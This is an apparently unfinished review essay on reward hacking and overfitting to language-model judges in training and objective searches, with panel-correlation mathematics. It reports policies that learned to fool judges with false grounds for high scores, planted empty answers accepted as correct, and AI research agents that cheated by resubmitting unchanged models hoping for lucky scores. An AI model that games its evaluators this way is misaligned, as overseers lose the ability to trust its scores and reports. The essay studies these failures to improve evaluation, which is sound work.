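A model judge's scores and human scores can drift apart even when nobody changes a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times each, while another copy graded each draft and suggested improvements. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities also graded the drafts using the same rubric. Three people graded each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same sequence of rewrites.

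The GPT-3.5 judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last rewrite. The judge and the humans agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also improved in the later drafts.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one draft at a time and no earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on what the model had just read as well as on the model itself. The judge always saw at least one earlier draft, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when judge and author saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so the judge was probably not just assuming that each new draft was better than the last. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model, given the same context, make the same mistakes about what counts as good writing.

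This is judge-specific error in a narrow sense, since the same model didn't make it without the conversation history. Re-scoring the text in a fresh conversation would have exposed the error with little extra work. The loop also resembles objective search more than training does, because it revised a text in response to scores, but it carried every rewrite forward instead of selecting the best.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

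The second opinion revealed the problem in all these cases, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it did not.

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 examples to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The trained judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge graded the policies on 1,000 requests they had not trained on.

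With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their reference scores rose and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is the same pattern of judge-specific error that Gao and colleagues found.

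With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores ended up high. The reference score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found a problem that the two curves did not show: the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked. Across the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently wrote text that gave the judge false grounds for a high score. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against this trick, but the trick kept working.

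The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a standard baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, one of the strongest models of 2025, scored 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges did less well on this benchmark, so the deception didn't transfer equally from every policy.

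A judge's agreement with the reference on ordinary answers did not predict which outcome would follow. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | low |
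| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | high |

Copying the reference judge's reasoning was the deciding factor, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that detailed supervision is valuable. Another possible explanation is that the smaller judges also picked up the reference judge's blind spots, so a policy that learned to fool them could fool the reference judge too. This can't fully explain the result, because none of these judges learned from GPT-4.1.

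The training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1 all made the same error, but the result doesn't show that all language models would. The Qwen judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, which, like GPT-4.1, comes from OpenAI. Judges from other companies might have noticed the trick, and the researchers did notice it once they read the outputs. Agreement from a second judge therefore rules out only the errors that judge doesn't make. A team that checks the winner of an objective search with one new language-model judge faces the same limitation, and reading a few dozen outputs is a quick extra precaution.

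Evidence is mixed on whether such tricks also fool judges from other companies. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that exploits found against two of its judges partly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, which belongs to another family, while exploits found against a smaller judge hardly did. It also describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) on school maths problems, in which the judge passed more and more of the policy's answers although their accuracy stayed flat. Those errors transferred across judge families. Because the correct answers were known, this is firmer evidence of shared error than a disagreement between two models would be.

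### Rubrics that mislead every judge

Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. One judge supplied the reward, and three others, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference.

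The researchers looked only at rubric items that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check, to separate what the policy learned in training from faults it already had. They then calculated the share of these items that all three reference judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

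Much of the apparent progress under the weaker judge therefore came from errors specific to that judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on the medical questions under GPT-4o-mini. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many such mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges accepted answers that met only part of a requirement or merely touched on the right topic.

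Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three reference judges compare the policy trained under the stronger judge with the original model. Given the medical rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

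About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised faults. The policy had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Every judge that applied the rubric shared this error, so adding judges would not have exposed it, but asking the same judges a broader question did. That broader verdict also came from language models, and no people compared the two sets of answers, but the increase in false claims makes it credible.

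Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same weakness in models that read images as well as text. Their policies had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the rewards came from fixed rules instead of a judge. One rule scored only the form of an answer and favoured refusals. Under that rule, the reference judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, classed 42.6% of the smallest policy's answers as exploiting the reward, compared with 18.3% for the largest. The share was higher still among answers that earned more reward than the original model's. This problem resembles judge-specific error, with a rule in place of the judge, because the reference judge could detect it.

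One comparison by Yao and colleagues shows how a reference can lose its independence. Rewarding the policy for describing visual evidence increased exploitation from 25.5% to 27.7% on safety questions, where a keyword check awarded the reward, and reduced it from 10.0% to 8.5% on chart questions, where a model judge did. They conclude that reliable checking is what matters. But the two checks were applied to different tasks, and the model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also the reference. Part of the improvement on charts could come from the policy learning what that model scores highly.

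### Predicting which errors training will exploit

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how risky it is to train against. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with gpt-oss-120b as the final grader. When gpt-oss-20b supplied the reward, its scores from 0 to 10 matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings. Yet training on the scores produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The scores led to fewer ties, which matters because the training method learns only from differences between answers to the same question. Most of the gains were small, and some may come from shared preferences, since the training judge and final grader belong to the same model family.

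An inaccurate judge does no harm if the policy never gives an answer that triggers its mistakes. Lyu and colleagues used this to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with whole-number answers, using one of seven language-model judges in each run. The largest judge had 35 billion parameters. A rule-based program also checked the answers but didn't affect the reward. They tracked 14 known types of empty answer, which some judges mark as correct even though they contain no solution.

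For each type they calculated its exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces it × how often the judge accepts it

The policy generated 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them are of one type and the judge accepts half of those, the policy receives about five undeserved rewards per step. If another type makes up only 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, the policy receives about 0.7 per step. The policy should therefore learn the first type sooner, even though the second exploits a worse flaw in the judge.

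Such answers rarely occurred naturally (19 in 174,760 responses), so the researchers replaced about a quarter of the answers in the policy's earlier training data with examples of them. They counted a type as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check, ten steps later.

This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the type the policy produced most often came first in only 2. The method's predictions, which the researchers recorded before training, were also right in all six runs with two planted types, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and in three of four runs where a rule blocked one type.

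Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the training method compares each reward with the average for those eight answers, then divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a fraction *q* of them, each accepted answer counts for

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and about 0.5 when it accepts six in eight. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence where honest attempts rarely succeed.

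The judges in this experiment largely made different errors. One judge accepted each type on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Other judges accepted some types more than half the time. Policies exploited the more accurate of two closely related judges in all three of its runs on hard problems, but the less accurate judge in only one, as the judges' exposures predicted.

The evidence covers one small policy and a list of known tricks, most of them planted by researchers. In a complementary experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants biases in the judge, so that researchers know exactly which error the policy could exploit. Neither experiment shows how often a more capable policy would invent an unlisted trick.

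If the same reasoning holds for an objective search, a judge's quirk affects the search only when the proposing program produces a candidate that triggers it. The carsick judge can't push the driving team's search toward gentle braking if all the cars brake alike. The team could use a first batch of cars to look for such quirks, but later batches might trigger quirks that the first did not. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second type of empty answer overtook the first after training had changed what the policy produced.

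## What has happened in searches over reward functions, prompts and rubrics?

An objective search changes the objective itself, unlike those training experiments. Few published searches report enough about their evaluators to show whether the result suits anyone else. The driving team modelled its search on REvolve, which is one of the more detailed accounts of a search with human evaluators.

### Seven rounds of REvolve

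Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve on three simulated tasks: driving a car, running with a human-shaped body and opening a door with a robot hand. Each round had five steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as short programs. After the first round, it did this by changing one part of an earlier reward function or combining parts of two.
2. A reinforcement learning program trained one agent on each reward function. For driving, this kept 16 high-end processors busy for about 50 hours.
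3. Ten people each watched 20 pairs of videos and chose the better of each pair or called a tie. They also ticked boxes to show what was good and what needed work.
4. The Elo system, best known from chess, turned their choices into ratings.
5. Each new reward function joined one of 13 groups if its rating was at least the group's average.

After seven rounds, the highest-rated reward function won.

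Every agent starts with an Elo rating of 1500. When agent A meets agent B, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (actual result − E), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two agents have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. An agent with a 76-point lead has an expected result of 0.61.

The evaluators made 1,400 comparisons, so each of the 112 reward functions appeared in about 25 on average. Some comparisons paired videos from different rounds, which put early and late agents on one scale and avoided the shifting standards that make ordinary scores hard to compare.

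The search got information from the ticked boxes that it did not get from the ratings. In one example, the evaluators approved of a car's lane keeping, speed and turns but not its steering, so GPT-4 squared the unsteadiness term in the reward function to penalize large swings more. A complaint from one evaluator who felt carsick could change the reward function in the same way, without majority support.

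Hazra and colleagues report using ten volunteer evaluators in each round of REvolve, but they do not say in the main text or the appendix on the ratings whether the same ten came back. The same ten people's preferences may have guided the whole search, or the researchers may have rotated evaluators by recruiting new volunteers every round, for a total of up to 70 people.

### What new evaluators thought of the winners

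Hazra and colleagues compared their method with others, including the simpler one in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which builds each round only on the best reward function so far. They ran both their own method and *Eureka*'s twice, once with human evaluators and once with a formula that scored each agent automatically. For the final comparison, they recruited people who had not taken part in the search.

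| Source of the reward function | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human evaluators | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human evaluators | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The most useful comparison here is between the two versions of REvolve, one guided by people and the other by a formula. No evaluator's taste could have influenced the formula version. New people preferred the human-guided version on all three tasks, which they would have had no reason to do if it had only learned to please its original evaluators. At least some of what those evaluators rewarded therefore seems to appeal to others. The human-guided version also had the ticked boxes, which may explain part of its lead.

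The ratings come without margins of error, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Elo ratings that move by up to 32 points per vote keep fluctuating no matter how many votes are cast. By a rough calculation that assumes no ties, the gap between two equally good agents would have a standard deviation of about 76 points after many votes. The human-guided version led by 46, 72 and 70 points, so any one of these leads could be luck.

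The new evaluators' verdicts also can't show how much of the original gain was lost, because Hazra and colleagues report no verdicts from the original evaluators on the same videos. The Elo ratings from the search can't fill this gap, because they depend on the opponents, and the search compared each agent with related agents rather than with a rival method's best agent. The original ten evaluators could have judged the final pairs as well. If they had preferred the human-guided version much more strongly than the new evaluators did, the difference would have been a direct estimate of overfitting to the panel.

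In the driving comparison, the new evaluators rated the REvolve car almost level with an expert human driver, at 1575 against 1586. Hazra and colleagues also measured how long cars lasted in heavier traffic, a test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. A car trained there with the same reward function lasted an average of only 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all of them. Cars trained with Eureka's and the experts' reward functions averaged 99 and 71 steps. Hazra and colleagues suspect the car's vision system, which sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward function may not be the cause. Either way, showing short clips of the original streets to more people would not have revealed the problem.

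### Overfitting to the training algorithm

In the original Eureka, Ma and colleagues scored each reward function by the benchmark's own measure of success, such as whether a robot hand completed its task, and used no judges. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions. The winners beat reward functions written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Before reporting each winner's score, they trained new agents on it five times, which removes the luck of a single training run. Any flaw in the measure of success remains, because the same measure selected the winner and graded it.

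Starting every round from a single winner would be riskier with a small panel. If a car wins because of one judge's quirk, all sixteen cars in the next round descend from it, whereas REvolve also keeps other lineages that don't share the quirk. The new evaluators preferred REvolve's agents to those from the human-guided Eureka, but REvolve may simply search better.

Later work still avoids judges where possible. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) search for reward functions that help a robot move through crowds. They screen candidates with simple rules, then with briefly trained agents, and fully train agents only in the last stage. Their robot reached its goal 93.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for one trained with a reward function from Eureka.

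Even without judges, a reward function can overfit to the algorithm that learns from it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent tries to avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the trained agents did, then changed how heavily the agents weighed future rewards and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Training with one of the reward functions led to a score of 232,055 points with one learning algorithm and 107 with another.

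Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward function and choose an algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One participant tried a reward function that earned 138,092 points with a standard algorithm, then submitted another that earned 1,031 with the same algorithm.

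This test was quite strict. It counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice under any of three standard algorithms. Most participants made about four attempts, which gave them around nine chances to fail. They also knew that the researchers would train the final agent with the participant's own algorithm, so they had no reason to look for a reward function that worked with others.

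New judges would not reveal this problem to the driving team, because the judges would still be watching cars trained with the same algorithm. The problem matters only if the team reuses the reward function with a different algorithm, so it does no harm if the trained car is the final product.

The same study gives a reason to have people judge behaviour, as REvolve's evaluators do, instead of writing reward functions themselves. It found that 53% of participants submitted reward functions that encouraged the wrong behaviour in some layouts, such as staying beside the water forever. Most had chosen each number by asking how good a situation was, without considering that the agent would add up its rewards over time.

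### Does a prompt tuned to one judge please another?

Testing a prompt takes much less compute than training a car, so prompt searches often use a single language model for all the scoring. Re-scoring the winning prompt with a different model also takes little compute, but results have been reported for only a few searches, and they are mixed.

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) is the most direct test. It searched for prompts that helped four language models answer legal questions, using either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, and then scored each set of prompts with the other judge. Prompts tuned to the strict judge tended to contain narrow, case-specific instructions and carried over poorly to the lenient judge. Those tuned to the lenient judge were more general and carried over better, sometimes scoring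 higher with the strict judge than prompts tuned to it.

The researchers recommend searching with a lenient judge, but their evidence is limited to one pair of judges, which came from different companies and probably differed in more than strictness. The result does show that overfitting can depend on the judge, even when the search method and the questions stay the same.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a more reassuring check. Llama 3.3 had both guided the search and scored the final prompts, so the researchers had models from other families re-score the same answers for ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival method. Their method still scored higher under every judge. This supports the ranking of the two methods but doesn't show that either method's scores were accurate, because the gap would look much the same if both sets of prompts had overfit to Llama 3.3 equally.

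*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, where the gain held up under another company's judge, also compared both judges with a human annotator on whether sources supported the claims made. Each judge agreed with the annotator 80% of the time, and where the two judges differed, the original one was more lenient. This was only a spot check, with one annotator and 48 pairs of items.

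In the same project, the search's gains carried over to new tasks when it received a separate score for each aspect of an answer. When it received one combined score, the new prompts did worse than the original on those tasks. The project ran each version only twice. The agents tested by Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, did not need full scores.

### Failures in a commercial prompt search

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt searches for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One of these searches, described at the start, adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly but became no better at finding defects. The earlier rounds had shown no sign of this bias.

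The exact size of the rise in the pass rate, from 23.1% to 80.0%, is doubtful. None of the test suites Wahi lists has a case count that could produce both percentages, so the judge probably scored different numbers of explanations before and after the change.

Other scores rose for reasons that had little to do with a judge's taste.

| What happened | Change in the score | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
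| The search filled explanations with the judge's favourite terms | Pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | A judge without that preference |
| The search deleted a judge's rubric, and the software replaced its unreadable replies with a score of 3 out of 5 | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | Reading the replies |
| A faulty record marked a correct tax warning as a mistake, so the search removed the tax rules | Agreement with the record rose | Checking the record |
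| Agents under test found saved files that contained the answers | 100% correct, against 68.1% without the files | Repeating the test without the files |

Only the first row can be an example of overfitting to an evaluator. A new judge would probably miss the errors in the other three rows, because those errors came from the software, the records or the test environment.

Wahi also ran a search over rubrics, in which a program repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code-quality scores closer to reference scores. One version matched the reference exactly on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning (80%), but on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15 in the larger test, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

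This looks like overfitting to a small set of test items, but the evaluators changed as well. Senior engineers scored the first 15 repositories and settled their disagreements by discussion. A language model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, scored the other 39. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the new repositories on the drop from that of the new source of scores. Wahi acknowledges the mixed labels, and in one passage gives the size of the tuning set as 10 instead of 15.

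The best of four rounds of rewording the rubric matched 25 of the 54 repositories, the same as the original. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score, without changing the rubric, raised matches from 23 in the previous round to 28.

Wahi concludes that a language-model judge should only advise a search, and that fixed checks should be able to overrule it. The records give this some support. In about 50 rounds, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those were prompts that a reviewing judge had approved but that lowered measured results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. However, a fixed rule would not easily detect text that merely flatters a judge, and the re-test can also miss it if the same judge scores it.

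The study has one author and reports single runs. Its test suites contain between 9 and 100 cases, mostly under 20, and every agent and judge came from one model family. Wahi recorded failures as they turned up during other work, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. In the largest suite, Wahi kept some cases out of the search. The gain was almost the same on those cases (10.5 points) as on the rest (11.1 points), though a gain of 10.5 points amounts to only two of the 19 cases kept out.

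### The case for trusting a judge

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Evolution without an Oracle*, where they argue that a language-model judge can guide a search reliably if it answers small, concrete questions. Their system searches over solutions, not objectives. One model splits a request into requirements, such as that a chart must have a title. GPT-4o then marks each requirement as met or not met and suggests improvements, and a smaller model revises the best solutions.

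The argument is plausible, because there is little room for personal taste in deciding whether a chart has a title. The search was also short, with four solutions per round and three rounds of revision, so it had few opportunities to find the judge's weaknesses. The reported gains were large:

| Task | Before or without the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
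| Software tasks fully solved | 3.64% | 1.82% |
| Hard instructions followed completely | 72% | 95% |
| Reasoning and writing, out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| Charts, out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report no check of these gains by people or by a second model. They took the final scores in the last two rows from the judge that had guided the search, and they name no separate evaluator for the other rows.

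The software results are also mixed. The search met more individual requirements but fully solved fewer tasks, apparently one out of 55 instead of two. A difference of one task is too small to prove that the search did harm. Still, a search rewarded for each requirement gets no extra reward for meeting the last one, which may be the one that makes the program usable.

To show that the judge was reliable, Zhao and colleagues had it score the same charts repeatedly, with more randomness in its answers or with noise added to the images. Agreement was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores therefore contained little random error, but they could still have been biased, as Kishore's simulated judges illustrate.

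### Automated researchers and unseen tests

The most encouraging evidence comes from a search on a much larger scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each candidate was a complete training method, including its objective and data, so this is close to an objective search. The evaluators were three to five benchmarks, some scored by fixed rules and others by language-model judges.

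The researchers set aside another benchmark for each behaviour, which the agents never saw. For all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on this unseen benchmark. The researchers then used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen one. They therefore added Petri, an automated audit in which a language model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every case.

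These tests changed both the tasks and the way of scoring them, so the gains can't have come entirely from fitting either one. But beating an untrained model is a weak test. It shows that some of the improvement was real, not how much the search score was inflated. Chen and colleagues note that each winner's score is too high because the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods.

Some agents tried to exploit this. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became the reported winner.

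In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri audit to score more than 50 attempts. The best attempt scored 65%, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The experiment used Petri both to select the best attempt and to measure its success, so the 65% is a search score and may be inflated by that selection.

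In the main experiment, the agents also had to do well on several benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not succeed by exploiting one or two weak tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

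## Does a larger or more varied panel prevent the overfitting?

A larger panel of judges should protect a search from overfitting, much as combining several benchmarks did for Chen and colleagues, because one judge's quirk counts for less when nine others also vote. But this works only if the judges make different mistakes. If all ten get carsick, for example, the panel will favour a gently braking car as reliably as any one of them would.

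### How correlation limits a panel

Suppose each of J judges makes an error with variance σ² when scoring a candidate, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different judges. Averaging divides the sum by J and therefore its variance by J², which gives

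variance of the panel's average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The same expression equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. When ρ is positive, ρσ² is the shared error, which averaging does not reduce. The second term is judge-specific error and noise, which shrinks as the panel grows.

Independent judges would have an average error with variance σ² divided by their number. The number of independent judges that would match the actual panel is therefore

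effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, a panel is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, however many the team adds. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent judges, and a thousand are still equivalent to fewer than two.

The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing the best of a hundred candidates, where quality and each judge's error both have a variance of 1.

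| Panel | Effective number | Overstatement | Winner's target quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten judges, ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| Ten independent judges | 10 | 0.24 | 2.39 |

More rounds don't remove the limit. In the invented linear model with D = 9, ten judges with unrelated tastes reach 73% of the attainable quality. Ten judges whose tastes have a correlation of 0.5 reach 41%, and an unlimited number of them would reach only 43%.

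The formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, not their scores, so applying it requires knowing the target quality of at least some candidates.

### What disagreement measures

It is tempting to use disagreement as a warning sign and to trust the panel whenever its members give similar scores. Suppose the team measures disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's average. Subtracting the panel's average removes target quality and shared error, because both are the same in every judge's score. If no judge is stricter than the others across the board, the expected disagreement is

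(1 − ρ)σ² × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement therefore measures only judge-specific error and noise, which are the parts that averaging already reduces.

Suppose two panels each have ten judges, and each judge's error has a variance of 1. The judges on the first panel share no error, so their expected disagreement is 0.9 and the variance of their average error is 0.1. On the second panel, 90% of the error variance is shared, which lowers the expected disagreement to 0.09 but raises the variance of the average error to 0.91. A team that chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate average.

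Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic computed from the panel's scores can do better. Adding some amount to a candidate's target quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. For example, suppose all three driving judges give one car an 8 and another a 7. The first car may be one point better, or it may be one point worse, with all three judges overrating it by two points because its near misses with cyclists happen outside the frame. The scores are the same either way, so the team cannot calculate from them which is true. The team needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

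Outside evidence can also be misleading, because researchers who don't know the target quality often use a stronger judge's score in its place. They subtract that score from each panel member's score to estimate the member's error, so any mistake by the stronger judge appears in every estimate and looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab simulated a panel whose average error had a true variance of 0.625. When the error variance of the substitute score rose from 0 to 1, the estimated variance rose from 0.621 to 1.626.

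Two stand-ins can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. The researchers calculate the panel's average error relative to each stand-in, then take the covariance between the two results, in which the stand-ins' errors cancel out. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. But suitable stand-ins may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, and the models' rankings of answers to open-ended prompts had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one must have been a poor guide to quality.

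### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the judges' errors directly. Nine language models from seven companies judged how pairs of statements were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models also judged which of two answers was better on RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies the correct choice. Each test had 1,000 items.

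| Test | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so a panel of similar judges, however large, would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. The real panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent judges who were individually as accurate. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

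Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a team can identify that judge only if it already knows the right answers. But the comparison shows that adding weaker judges with similar errors can make a panel worse. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step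 by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

A team would therefore gain more from making the panel more varied than from adding similar judges. At a correlation of 0.39, doubling the panel from nine to eighteen would raise the effective number of judges only from 2.2 to about 2.4. Halving the correlation among the original nine would raise it to about 3.5.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as an error. Kohli also draws each label separately from the pool of human answers, which ignores any habits one person carries from item to item.

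Even so, models also resemble each other on other tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the models still often made the same mistakes.

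Models from different companies can also be near-duplicates. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A panel with both models would in effect count one model's judgments twice.

More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They warn that this trend could weaken panels of language-model judges.

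More accurate judges can still make a better panel, even if their errors are more correlated. The variance of the shared error, ρσ², limits a large panel's accuracy, and a more accurate judge has a smaller σ². If σ² falls from 1 to 0.7 while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the variance of the shared error still falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The measurements above all come from models of 2025 or earlier and from fixed sets of questions, so a team would have to measure the correlation again for its own judges and candidates.

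### Judges that resemble the candidates' author

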